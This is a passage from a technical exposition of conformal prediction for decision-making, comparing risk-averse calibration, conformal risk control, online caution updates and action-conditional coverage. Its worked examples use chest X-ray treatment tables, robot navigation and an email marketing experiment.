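The formula in ROCP's final step partly explains this success. As the previous section showed, it leads to a test for every patient once α is above 0.06. Testing is never the worst action for any diagnosis in the table, so ROCP then makes no critical mistakes. A policy of testing everyone would have matched ROCP at those values of α without any model, but Wang and Dobriban's comparison doesn't include one. The results for small α are better evidence for the algorithm, because its actions can still depend on the image.

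The comparison does show that RAC can be dangerous when misses cause large losses. A second experiment, a toy driving problem built from real road images, shows why. A detector estimates whether something is close ahead, on the left or on the right, and the car can keep going, stop, or turn left or right. A collision adds 60 to the loss. Stopping has a loss of 6 if the road ahead is clear and 2 if it is blocked. Turning into a free space has a loss of 5 if the road ahead is clear and 3 if it is blocked.

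Suppose the set contains two possibilities, that nothing is nearby and that something is ahead but both sides are free. Turning has a worst loss of 5 inside the set and stopping has a worst loss of 6, so the car turns under the maximin rule. But if there is a car on that side that the set doesn't account for, the loss from turning can be as high as 65. The maximin rule exposes the car to this risk in order to reduce the worst loss inside the set by one point. Under ROCP's rule, turning has a worst-case expected loss of 5 + 60α, so the car stops when α is above 1/60, or about 1.7%.

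In the experiment, ROCP did at least as well as every other method on both worst-case expected loss and actual loss for all values of α. RAC's actual loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03. This difference is due more to the loss table than to the setting. Both methods would choose similar actions if the worst collision were only slightly worse than an unnecessary stop.

### What these methods need to know

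Both algorithms require a complete loss table before they build any sets. Kiyani and colleagues leave open how well RAC works when the table is wrong. But coverage doesn't depend on the table, so if the hospital later corrects a loss, it can keep the old sets, apply maximin with the new table and still have a valid limit on the loss. That limit may be higher than necessary until the hospital rebuilds the sets.

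For example, suppose clinicians decide that delaying treatment to test a pneumonia patient has a loss of 8, not 3. The first patient's set is still {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, but the worst loss from testing within that set is now 8. Antibiotics and quarantine each have a worst loss of 7, so the doctor switches to one of them, and the limit becomes 7. If the hospital reran RAC at a price of 9, the set would shrink to {Pneumonia}, the doctor would choose antibiotics, and the limit would be 0. The old set was useful because it grouped diagnoses for which testing worked well, but testing no longer works well for pneumonia.

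The same problem arises when several people use one set. For the patient whose most likely diagnosis was Normal, with probability 0.32, RAC returned {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity} at a price of 9. That set is reasonable for a doctor deciding whether to order a test, but it would mislead a ward manager who needs to know whether the patient could go home, because it leaves out Normal. The hospital could build a separate set for each user, but staff would then see different lists for the same X-ray. If the hospital circulates only one list, it should include the recommended action and state which decision the list is for.

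The optimality results also depend on the model's probabilities, even though coverage doesn't. If a model gives every patient the same four probabilities, the limits are still valid, but RAC treats all patients alike. If the model is overconfident about images from one scanner, the sets for those images miss too often, and calibration compensates by enlarging everyone's sets. Patients from the other scanners then get larger sets and more tests than they need, while coverage for the first scanner may still be below 90%. Calibrating on all patients together can correct the average miss rate, but not errors that differ between groups. As with age bands, the hospital can calibrate separately for each scanner if it has enough held-out cases.

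## Can a decision be calibrated directly, without a prediction set?

RAC fits its prediction sets to a loss table, but it still uses held-out cases to calibrate coverage, which counts every miss equally. A hospital could instead use those cases to calibrate the treatment decision itself, if it had a decision rule with an adjustable level of caution and a target for the average loss.

Suppose the hospital sends a patient home if the model's probability of Normal is above a threshold λ, and orders further testing otherwise. A higher λ means more caution, and at λ = 1 everyone has a test. For now, the hospital wants to limit only the harm to sick patients it sends home. It counts a loss of 1 for sending home a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19, 0.9 for one with lung opacity, and 0 in every other case. (These are the losses for no action in the original table, divided by ten.)

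### How conformal risk control picks the setting

A rule for choosing λ comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It requires a loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as caution rises. Let α now stand for the highest acceptable expected loss. With n held-out cases, the hospital picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss of the n cases at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

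The B stands in for the new patient's loss. Nobody knows that loss yet, so the rule assumes the worst.

With 999 held-out X-rays, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 0.1, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 100. The total loss can therefore be at most 99, an average of 99/999 or about 0.0991 per X-ray. Suppose the hospital considers four thresholds and finds these made-up results.

| Threshold λ | Patients sent home | Total loss |
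|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 540 | 127.4 |
| 0.70 | 492 | 103.1 |
| 0.72 | 481 | 98.6 |
| 0.80 | 430 | 70.9 |

The rule selects 0.72. If no threshold had passed, the hospital would test everyone.

To see why the new patient's expected loss is at most 0.1, suppose the hospital knew the losses of all 1,000 patients, including the new one. Let λ* be the smallest setting at which those losses total at most 100. Such a setting exists because the loss is zero when everyone is tested.

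1. The hospital's λ is at least λ*. At the hospital's λ, the 999 losses total at most 99 and the new patient adds at most 1, so all 1,000 total at most 100.
2. More caution never raises the loss, so the new patient's loss at the hospital's λ is no higher than at λ*.
3. The value of λ* depends on the 1,000 patients as a group, whichever of them is new. By exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of them. The expected loss at λ* is therefore the average of the 1,000 losses there, which is at most 0.1.

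The rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. If the cases are independent and the model's probabilities vary continuously, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 0.098 here. Split conformal prediction is a special case, in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With 19 X-rays and α = 0.1, the number of misses plus 1 can be at most 2, so the rule allows one miss and the cutoff is the 18th of the 19 scores, as before.

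Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps. A model marked the pixels that might belong to a polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.1, the loss averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 0.0114, so the loss exceeded the target in many splits. A hospital that calibrates only once could therefore exceed the target by chance, just as its coverage could fall below target by chance.

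### When caution has a cost

The loss so far does not count needless tests. In the full table, a healthy patient has a loss of 0 at home and 6 with a test, so more caution makes that patient worse off. Step 2 of the proof then fails, and the guarantee can fail too.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three patients. The losses below follow the same pattern, with a maximum of 6 and a target of 4.

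| Patient | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (most cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Two of the patients are held-out cases and the third is new. The rule accepts a setting if the two known losses plus 6 come to at most 12. If A is new, the rule picks setting 1, because the losses of B and C total 6 there, and A's loss is 6. If B is new, the rule skips setting 1 and picks setting 2, where B's loss is 6. If C is new, it picks setting 3, where C's loss is 6. The expected loss is therefore 6, which is 1.5 times the target.

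Any of the four settings would have met the target if fixed in advance, since the three patients' average loss is never above 4. The failure comes entirely from how the rule selects a setting. It picks one where the known losses are low, and in this example the missing patient's loss is high at that setting.

With more settings to choose from, it is more likely that a risky one passes by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a case in which every setting except the safest gives each patient a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of the other settings. With p = 0.3, a target of 0.1 and 19 held-out cases, a risky setting passes if at most one case has a loss, which happens about 1% of the time. The new patient's expected loss is 0.03 with 10 risky settings, 0.19 with 100 and 0.30 with 1,000.

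*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) returns to this example and shows that more data has the opposite effect. With 199 held-out cases, a risky setting almost never passes by luck, and even 1,000 risky settings do no harm.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a simple repair, which replaces each patient's loss at a given setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises with caution and is never below the real one, so the guarantee holds again. The repair is useless for the X-ray table. The most cautious setting tests everyone, so a healthy patient now has a loss of at least 6 at every threshold. The proof also requires every patient's loss at the most cautious setting to be within the target. The hospital therefore can't set a target below 6, and testing everyone already meets a target of 6.

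### What the 2026 papers recover

In the three-patient example, the selection effect is 2. A rule that could use all three patients' losses would pick setting 1, where the average loss is 4, but leaving out each patient in turn raises that patient's own loss to 6. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that if leaving out a case raises its own expected loss by at most β, an agent who aims for α − β has an expected loss of at most α. When loss falls steadily with caution, β is zero and the original guarantee follows.

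The drawback is that β must be estimated. Angelopoulos does this with the bootstrap, which resamples the held-out cases to imitate fresh data. One test used ImageNet photographs and a classifier that answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, with a goal of 90% accuracy among the answers. With 1,000 held-out cases, β was about 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above 90% with the corrected one. In a test on polyp images, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that lay outside the polyp, β was only 0.00007.

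These values suggest that the selection effect is often small for real models. But no theorem yet shows that the bootstrap estimate is reliable, so the corrected rule's guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. For smooth losses, Angelopoulos proves that β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as long as the average loss crosses the target steeply and only once. That result doesn't cover the X-ray rule directly, because a patient's loss jumps when λ passes the model's probability for that patient.

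Aldirawi and colleagues avoid estimating anything. They limit the agent to m settings fixed in advance and prove that, with independent cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

D = B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 settings and a maximum loss of 1, D is 0.0563 with 1,000 held-out cases, 0.0178 with 10,000 and 0.0056 with 100,000. A hospital with 1,000 cases that wants an expected loss of 0.1 must therefore aim for 0.0437. With the same 1,000 cases, doubling the number of settings to 200 raises D only to 0.0606. A better proof could not remove the excess, because the paper also constructs populations in which the rule overshoots by an amount of order √(ln m / n).

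The theorem also needs a fallback, a last setting whose expected loss is within the adjusted target. Testing everyone can't be the fallback if the hospital counts needless tests as a loss. With the full table divided by ten, testing a healthy patient has a loss of 0.6, so if half the patients are healthy, testing everyone has an average loss of at least 0.3. To promise an expected loss of at most 0.1, the hospital would already have to know a threshold that meets the adjusted target of 0.0437.

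The paper's experiment with real photographs has this difficulty. A detector listed the objects in each image, and the loss combined missed objects with a penalty for long lists. With 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 0.33, the formula gives an adjusted target near 0.29. The fallback's average loss was above that, at about 0.32, so the theorem probably doesn't apply. The adjusted rule's loss still exceeded 0.33 in only about 1% of random splits, compared with 48% for the standard rule. The 48% is to be expected, because the standard rule's average loss was close to 0.33, and a method that meets its target exactly on average will exceed it about half the time. The adjusted rule achieved its lower loss with longer lists, which averaged 8.7 objects instead of 5.1.

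### Adjusting caution after every loss

Held-out cases are no help if the future differs from them in unknown ways. A robot among pedestrians has this problem, partly because its own movements affect what it meets next. In Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, the agent learns its level of caution while it works. (Their formulas use a setting that rises with boldness. Here a higher κ means more caution, to match the rest of the section.)

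At each step t, the agent acts with caution κ_t and then observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1. It updates its caution by

κ_{t+1} = κ_t + η(ℓ_t − ε),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is a positive step size. A loss above the target makes the agent more cautious, and a loss below it makes the agent bolder.

The guarantee rests on one assumption, which Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". There must be a level κ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever caution stays at or above κ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. This has to hold whatever the data. The K steps allow for a robot that can't stop at once. If the agent starts no higher than κ_safe + η, then after any T ≥ K steps

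average loss ≤ ε + ((κ_safe − κ_1)/η + K) / T.

The proof starts by adding up the updates, which gives an exact equation:

average loss = ε + (κ_{T+1} − κ_1) / (ηT).

The average loss can therefore stay well above the target only if caution keeps rising, and caution can't rise above κ_safe + Kη. Caution moves by at most η per step, so before exceeding this limit for the first time, it must have been above κ_safe for the previous K steps. The average loss over those steps was at most ε, so caution did not rise overall. It was therefore already above the limit when those steps began, so this can't be the first time.

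With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05, a starting caution of 0, a safe level of 1 and K = 5, the extra term is (1/0.05 + 5)/T = 25/T. The average loss is at most 0.35 after 100 steps, 0.125 after 1,000 and 0.1025 after 10,000, so the bound is weak for an agent that makes only 100 decisions. A step size of 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.17 after 100 steps but makes caution swing widely.

The bound doesn't control when the losses occur. For example, an agent might have two actions, a reckless one that always has a loss of 1 and a safe one that always has a loss of 0. It takes the reckless action whenever its caution is at or below 0, and it starts at 0 with a step size of 1. The first loss raises its caution to 0.9. Nine safe steps bring it back to 0, and the agent takes the reckless action again. Its average loss is exactly 0.1, as guaranteed, but it would have been 0 if the agent had always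 taken the safe action.

The method's only assumption about the data is eventual safety, but this can be hard to satisfy. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the method to robots that predict each other's paths, which requires a limit on the prediction errors to ensure that a cautious enough setting exists. Its bound is on the average gap between the collision constraints computed from the predicted and true paths, so a collision is still possible. The agent must also see its loss after each decision, but a hospital may not see it if the patients it sends home never return.

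### Early tests in simulation

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In the first, a robot had to cross a crowded square where the simulated pedestrians followed recorded movements of real people. A caution setting determined how strongly the robot avoided their predicted positions, and the aim was to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more.

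| Method | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes, each time |
| Direct calibration, lowest step size | 20.0 s | Yes |
| Direct calibration, three higher step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | No |
| Fixed high caution | Never | No |

The prediction-set method enlarged its sets after any wrong prediction, even about a pedestrian far from the robot's path. The sets sometimes left the robot nowhere to go, and people in the recording then walked into it. Direct calibration reacted only to people who came close. But all the results come from one video with one start and one goal. The bound holds for every step size, yet the robot avoided collisions only when the step size was large enough. Its closest approach on the collision-free runs was between 1.1 and 1.3 metres, which is consistent with an average of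 two metres.

In the manufacturing simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt. A faster belt brought more items but also a higher share of failed grasps, and the target failure rate was 5%. The method did about as well as an agent that knew the right speed from the start. A standard learning algorithm that tried to maximise successful grasps made more of them but exceeded the target failure rate.

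The calibration can't show whether the target was a good one, because it uses only the failure rate. By the simulation's formulas, the speed with a 5% failure rate gives about 4.75 successful grasps and 0.25 failures per step, while full speed gives 8 successes and 2 failures. Full speed is therefore better unless one failure outweighs about 1.9 successes.

In the trading simulation, an agent bought or short-sold a stock every hour for five years. It had to keep losses from its losing trades to at most 25% a year, before counting any gains. The agent stayed within this limit whether its forecasts were good or bad. With good forecasts, it earned high returns, second only to a strategy that traded on every forecast and broke the limit. Other strategies earned more when the forecasts were bad.

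### Limiting how far a new policy can go

An agent often has an old policy with an acceptable record and a new one that promises more. Prinster and colleagues use the old policy's record to decide how far to move towards the new one. Both policies must give a probability for each action, and the old policy's expected loss must be within the target. The combined policy makes the probability of each action proportional to

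the smaller of (new probability) and (c × old probability),

where c is a cap. A very low cap reproduces the old policy and a very high one the new policy.

Suppose that, for a group of similar patients, the old policy sends 10% home and tests 90%, while the new one sends 80% home and tests 20%. With c = 2, the smaller of the new policy's share and c times the old policy's share is 0.2 for both actions, so the combined policy sends half the patients home. With c = 4, the smaller values are 0.4 for home and 0.2 for testing, so it sends two thirds home.

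To estimate the loss of a policy that nobody has tried, the hospital reweights its old cases. At c = 2, the chance of going home is five times the old one, so each patient whom the old policy sent home counts five times. Each patient it tested counts 0.56 times. Say that the record has 100 patients, that the old policy sent ten of them home, and that one of those ten was sick, with a loss of 1. The weights add up to 100. As in conformal risk control, the hospital then adds an imaginary new patient with the worst loss and the highest weight. The estimate is

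(5 + 5) / (100 + 5) = 0.095,

which is within a target of 0.1. At c = 4 the estimate is 0.125, which is too high. The rule starts from the lowest cap and stops before the first one that fails, at about 2.2 here. Without the imaginary patient, the estimate for the new policy would be 0.08, and the hospital would have adopted it in full on the evidence of ten people.

The expected loss need not fall steadily as the cap falls, so the guarantee again has an extra term. This term grows with how much the chosen cap changes when one held-out case changes. The change is large in this small example, where the rule would have approved the new policy outright if the one sick patient had been healthy. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a record this short. It also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation to find in practice, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. The patient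 population must stay the same too, because the method corrects only for the change in policy.

In one of their experiments, they filtered the claims in a language model's answers to medical questions to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Stricter filtering can raise this share by removing true claims. They used a variant of conformal risk control that starts at the most cautious setting. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

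The policy method itself faced three kinds of search, in which an agent chooses what to try next and some choices are unusable:

- When choosing training data for three prediction tasks, it kept unusable choices near the 20% target while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the limit.
- When a small language model proposed sequences in a test that imitates the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of proposals became unusable without a limit. Moderate limits, which still allowed over 60%, gave slightly better final results.
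- In a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% target, it stayed well below the target and found solutions about as good as the standard method's, or better. The standard method exceeded 40% at all three of the settings tried.

The limit could improve results because the agent wasted fewer trials. That benefit depends on unusable choices being worthless as well as risky. In a clinic, sending more people home spares healthy patients a test, so limiting how many are sent home means testing more healthy patients.

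### Compared with choosing from a prediction set

Direct calibration controls the loss that matters to the agent and ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the action, but it lacks two advantages of a prediction set. With 90% sets, the hospital could attach a limit of 0, 3 or 6 to each patient's loss, while conformal risk control bounds only the average loss. The sets also keep their coverage if clinicians revise the loss table, whereas a threshold calibrated for the old losses has no guarantee for the new ones.

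The guarantee also doesn't show whether the family of decisions is any good. Suppose half the patients are sick, and sending a sick patient home has a loss of 1. A hospital that ignores the X-rays and picks patients at random can send home 20% of them and meet a target of 0.1. A hospital with a good model could send home every healthy patient and meet the same target.

A good model can even lead the rule to send home more sick patients than necessary. Suppose the model's probability of Normal is above 0.7 for every healthy patient and spread between 0 and 0.3 for the sick. A threshold of 0.5 would make no mistakes. But conformal risk control takes the smallest threshold that meets the target, so it picks one below 0.3 and sends home about one sick patient in five. The hospital can prevent this by allowing only thresholds of at least 0.5, but it has to add that restriction itself.

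The opposite complaint is that an agent can meet a risk target without doing anything useful. Testing everyone meets any target for harm to patients sent home, and the robot with fixed high caution hit nobody but never reached its destination. Choosing the least cautious setting that meets the target partly solves this, but it fails if every setting in the family is too cautious. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest building the family from predictions of both utility and loss. At each setting, the agent would take the action with the highest predicted utility among those whose predicted loss is low enough. They add that their theory doesn't guarantee any level of utility.

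Including the harm from caution in the loss answers the complaint more fully, but the loss then no longer falls steadily as caution increases, and the guarantee becomes weaker or needs more data. An agent that can put a number on both kinds of error may not need a target, because it can choose the threshold with the lowest average loss on the held-out cases. Angelopoulos did this for the polyp images, with a loss that counted both missed and wrongly marked pixels, and estimated a selection effect of less than 0.0001. A target makes more sense when an outside authority sets the limit, or when people can't agree on how many needless tests are as bad as one missed pneumonia.

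A hospital can also combine the two approaches by keeping ordinary conformal sets and the maximin rule, but using conformal risk control to choose the size of the sets. Under maximin, a patient goes home only if the set is {Normal}. Enlarging the sets can change a decision from sending a patient home to ordering a test, but never the reverse, so the harm to patients sent home never increases as the sets grow. With 999 held-out X-rays, the hospital would choose the smallest sets for which that harm totals at most 99. The doctor would still see a list of diagnoses for each patient, though the lists' coverage might be above or below 90%.

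## Does a guarantee on average hold for each action taken?

Whether a hospital calibrates sets or thresholds, its guarantee is an average over all patients. A doctor who is about to send someone home needs a guarantee that patients sent home are rarely ill, which the average does not ensure.

### How far misses can pile up on one action

Suppose the sets miss in at most α of all cases, and the agent takes action a in a share f of them. A miss among the patients who receive a is also a miss among all patients, so

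P(miss | action a) = P(miss and action a) / f ≤ α / f.

With α = 0.05, the prediction sets for 1,000 patients may miss 50 diagnoses. If the doctor sends 100 of those patients (10%) home, all 50 misses could be among them. Half of the patients sent home would then have sets that miss their diagnosis, while the sets for the other 900 would all contain the right one. If an action is taken in 5% of cases or fewer, every one of those cases could be a miss, so marginal coverage gives no guarantee for that action.

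*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes an extreme case with two possible diagnoses and 90% coverage. The set contains both diagnoses for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the rest, so any treatment chosen from a single-diagnosis set is wrong. In the paper's test on seven skin conditions, single-diagnosis sets were correct more often than the target rate, but the conformal method did not guarantee this.

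One remedy is to lower the overall miss rate to αf. For a 95% guarantee on an action taken in 10% of cases, this requires 99.5% overall coverage and therefore very wide sets. Barber and colleagues reached the same result for groups that make up 10% of cases.

Calibrating only on the relevant cases is less wasteful. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) does this for cases that a data-dependent rule selects, such as patients marked for follow-up. As the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues explains, the rule must select the same cases whatever order the data are in, and the calibration uses only the held-out cases that are still exchangeable with the new one after selection. This gives a guarantee for one selected group, but the doctor needs one for all four actions at once.

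### One price for each action

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues set out a method for this in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*. They require, for every action a,

P(Y ∈ C(X) | maximin chooses a) ≥ 1 − α.

The maximin loss limit then holds for a share 1 − α of the patients who receive each treatment.

This requirement is hard to meet because it is circular. A hospital can define age groups before it builds any sets, but here the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine the groups in which coverage must hold. Suppose 200 patients have the set {Normal} and are sent home, and 40 of them are ill. Coverage in this group is 80%. The hospital then enlarges the sets for this group, and 100 of the patients now get a test. If 25 of the 40 ill patients are among those tested, 15 remain among the 100 still sent home, where coverage is now 85%. Enlarging the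 sets has changed both the group the hospital was trying to calibrate and the group of tested patients.

RAC gives each patient a level of coverage t by setting one price for coverage. Zhu and colleagues use a separate price λ for each action. In terms of losses, the method picks the t that minimises

v(x, t) − λ_a [t − (1 − α)],

where v(x, t) is the lowest loss limit available at coverage t and a is the action that achieves it. With one price for all actions, the term 1 − α would make no difference, and the rule would be RAC's. With separate prices, a patient whose coverage is below the target adds a charge to the action, and a patient above the target earns a credit.

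With α = 0.05, the target coverage is 0.95. For a patient whose model probability of Normal is 0.90, doing nothing has a limit of 0 at 0.90 coverage, and testing has a limit of 6 at full coverage. Each action's score is its limit plus a weight times the target coverage minus its own coverage, and a lower score is better. If the weight is 150 for doing nothing and 0 for testing, doing nothing scores 150 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 7.5 and testing scores 6, so testing is better. For a patient whose probability of Normal is 0.99, doing nothing scores 150 × (0.95 − 0.99) = −6, so the patient goes home. A high weight therefore restricts an action to the clearest cases.

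The algorithm starts with each action's penalty at zero. At each step it works out every patient's action and set, then raises the penalty for any action whose patients have coverage below 95% and lowers it for any action whose patients have coverage above 95%. Because it regroups the patients by action each time, it doesn't need the groups in advance. Like RAC, it repeats the calibration for each possible diagnosis of the new patient.

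Zhu and colleagues state that exchangeable data are enough for the guarantee to hold for every action, but their proof has two gaps. They classify the new patient by the action that follows from a calibration with the true diagnosis, while the doctor applies maximin to a final set assembled from four calibrations, and the two actions could differ. They also treat the function they minimise as if it had no jumps, although a tiny change in price can switch a patient's action. With a large sample, one patient barely changes the prices, so the guarantee may still nearly hold, but the measured coverage is better evidence than the theorem.

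They also give an upper limit on coverage, for independent cases without ties. With k actions and n calibration cases, it is

1 − α + k / ((n + 1)f).

This limit is loose for rare actions. With four actions, about 2,100 calibration images and an action taken in 2.7% of cases, the last term is 0.07, and the limit at α = 0.05 is above 100%.

### Why some policies no longer fit

Kiyani and colleagues proved that, with marginal coverage, the best sets and the best policy achieve the same average loss limit. For action-conditional coverage, Zhu and colleagues prove only that the best sets give a valid policy with the same average limit as the sets. There may be a better policy that no sets reproduce.

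A 90% guarantee can hold for an action overall but fail among the patients promised the lowest loss. For example, a hospital gives antibiotics to 90 patients. It promises 50 of them a loss of 0, which is right for the 41 who have pneumonia and wrong for the nine who have COVID-19. It promises the other 40, who all have pneumonia or lung opacity, a loss of at most 6, which is always right. Overall, 81 of the 90 promises hold, exactly 90%, but only 82% of the promises of zero loss do.

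To write this policy as sets, the hospital would give {Pneumonia} to the 50 patients and {Pneumonia, Lung Opacity} to the 40 patients. But maximin selects testing for {Pneumonia, Lung Opacity}, with a limit of 3. The 40 patients therefore move from antibiotics to testing, and coverage among the patients still given antibiotics is 82%. This switch would not break a marginal guarantee, since a miss counts the same whatever the action.

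Losing this policy matters little, because it gave 40 patients a treatment with a worse limit than a test, and including them only lowered the miss rate in the antibiotics group. Even a guarantee for each action is an average over the patients who receive that action, and a policy can improve the average by adding easy cases.

### What happened on the X-rays

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the same X-ray database and loss table as before, with α = 0.05.

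| Method | Mean set size | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-conditional | 3.37 | 4.87% | 1.11% | 2.72% | 91.31% |
| RAC | 3.25 | 30.94% | 0.68% | 0% | 68.38% |
| Split conformal with maximin | 2.47 | 4.72% | 0.14% | 0% | 95.13% |
| Best response | – | 44.45% | 1.82% | 0% | 53.73% |

Only the action-conditional method ever chose quarantine, for 115 of 4,234 patients. With this loss table, maximin chooses quarantine only if the set is {COVID-19}, so RAC and split conformal prediction never produced that set.

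RAC's overall coverage was 95.3%, as guaranteed. Zhu and colleagues report that coverage for one action, which they don't name, was 87.1% under RAC and 92.7% under their own action-conditional method. That action must have been sending patients home, because a miss rate of 12.9% among the 30.94% of patients RAC sent home comes to 3.99% of all patients, which is exactly RAC's reported rate of critical errors. The same calculation for the action-conditional method matches its reported rate of 0.35%, allowing for rounding. So about 85% of RAC's misses were among the 31% of patients it sent home.

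The action-conditional method's 92.7% is still below its 95% target. About 15 of the 206 patients sent home were ill, when about ten would have met the target, so chance could explain the gap.

The action-conditional method made fewer critical errors than RAC, but by the table's numbers it raised the average loss by roughly one point per patient. Out of every 100 patients, RAC sent home about 27 who were healthy, and the action-conditional method sent home between four and five. The other 22 or so healthy patients each had a loss of at least 6, or about 135 points in total, while sending home 3.6 fewer ill patients saved at most 36 points. With the harsher table, where untreated illness has ten times the loss, the same choices would save over 300 points and be well worth making.

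A doctor learns very little from sets that contain an average of 3.37 of the four possible diagnoses. For comparison, returning the full list 95% of the time and an empty list otherwise gives an average of 3.8. Zhu and colleagues argue that their method isn't overly cautious because its sets are only 3.7% larger than RAC's. But RAC's sets were already close to the full list, and the share of patients tested rose from 68% to 91%.

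A large set can still be useful. From {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, a doctor can tell that the patient is ill. But when nine in ten patients get the same test, the X-ray has little influence on treatment. Mehrtens and colleagues warn of this problem whenever there are few classes. When they grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained both.

The method did better on film recommendations, where the only actions are to recommend a film or not. It was the only method that kept misses within the target for both actions, and its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

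### When the treatment changes the outcome

When the outcome depends on the treatment, as recovery does, each treatment has its own prediction set. Maximin tends to pick treatments whose sets wrongly leave out a bad outcome, so even if the sets for two treatments each have 90% coverage, the chosen treatment's set can miss the outcome 20% of the time. With K treatments, each with a miss rate of α, the chosen treatment's miss rate can reach Kα. Calibrating each treatment to a miss rate of α/K would keep the chosen treatment's miss rate to at most α, but the sets would be much larger.

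Zheng and Jin instead require what they call policy-coupled coverage,

P(Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X))) ≥ 1 − α,

where π(X) is the treatment that maximin selects after comparing all the sets, and Y(π(X)) is the outcome under it. The sets for treatments that the patient doesn't receive may be wrong.

This requirement is also circular, but it is an average over all patients, and the equivalence with the best policy holds in both directions. Given any policy with valid loss limits, we can build sets for each patient by assigning the policy's treatment the outcomes that keep its loss within the limit, and every other treatment the full list of outcomes. If maximin chooses the policy's treatment, that treatment's set contains the actual outcome whenever the limit holds. If maximin chooses another treatment, that treatment's limit is at least as good, and its set must contain the actual outcome because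 it includes every outcome.

Zheng and Jin avoid the circularity by choosing the policy before calibrating the sets. They use one batch of data to model the outcome under each treatment, a second to choose the policy, and a third to calibrate sets that lead to the same policy. Calibration can use only past cases in which the person received the treatment the policy would choose. They weight each case by the inverse of the probability of that treatment, so the hospital must know or estimate how doctors chose treatments in the past.

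They tried the method on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, in which a random two thirds received an email. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. Converted to losses, their table is:

| | Visit | No visit |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| No email | 0.75 | 0.60 |

RAC, the method used for comparison, made one set per customer and ignored the effect of the email. For every α from 0.02 to 0.20, the policy-coupled method had coverage close to the target and a better average guarantee, while RAC had more coverage than it needed. In an earlier simulation, RAC had slightly too little coverage, so ignoring the effect of an action can make coverage too high or too low.

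At small α, the gain came from customers who got no email. The new method gave more of them the set {no visit}, with a limit of 0.60 instead of 0.75. At larger α, it sent more emails, and emailed customers almost always got the set {visit}, with a limit of 0.10.

The bound by action frequency matters for those emails. Suppose a customer would visit with probability 0.3 after an email and 0.2 without one. The expected loss is 0.66 with an email and 0.63 without. But at any weight on coverage below about 0.93, the formula for the best sets selects the email, with a promised loss limit of 0.10 that is exceeded 70% of the time. The average guarantee can still hold if other customers' sets are right often enough. If the firm emails no more than a tenth of its customers at α = 0.1, the loss could exceed the promised limit for every customer it emails.

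### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, and coverage can fall far below the target without it. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney disease models that were developed on one public dataset and then applied to hospital records from another. The target was 90%, but coverage on the new patients was between 22% and 25%. Two of the models gave at least 99% of patients a single label, so a user could not have told from the size of the sets that about three quarters of them were wrong.

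Other medical examples are less extreme. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports that all the methods reached their target coverage on eye photographs from the original dataset but fell short on photographs from another. For one of the two networks, coverage at a 90% target fell to between 66% and 77%. Mehrtens and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained on tissue images from three clinics and tested on images from two others. Changing only the proportion of tumour images also broke the guarantee.

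Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new site can restore the coverage, as it did in the tissue study with 1,000 images from the new clinics. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* shows that recalibrating can also enlarge the prediction sets. For one network, calibrating on a tenth of a new site's labelled data raised coverage there from 75.4% to 95.4%, but the average set grew from 1.04 to 1.91 labels and the share of scans with a single label fell from 95% to 21%. A clinic that skips further checks only when the set has a single label would then have to review most of its scans.

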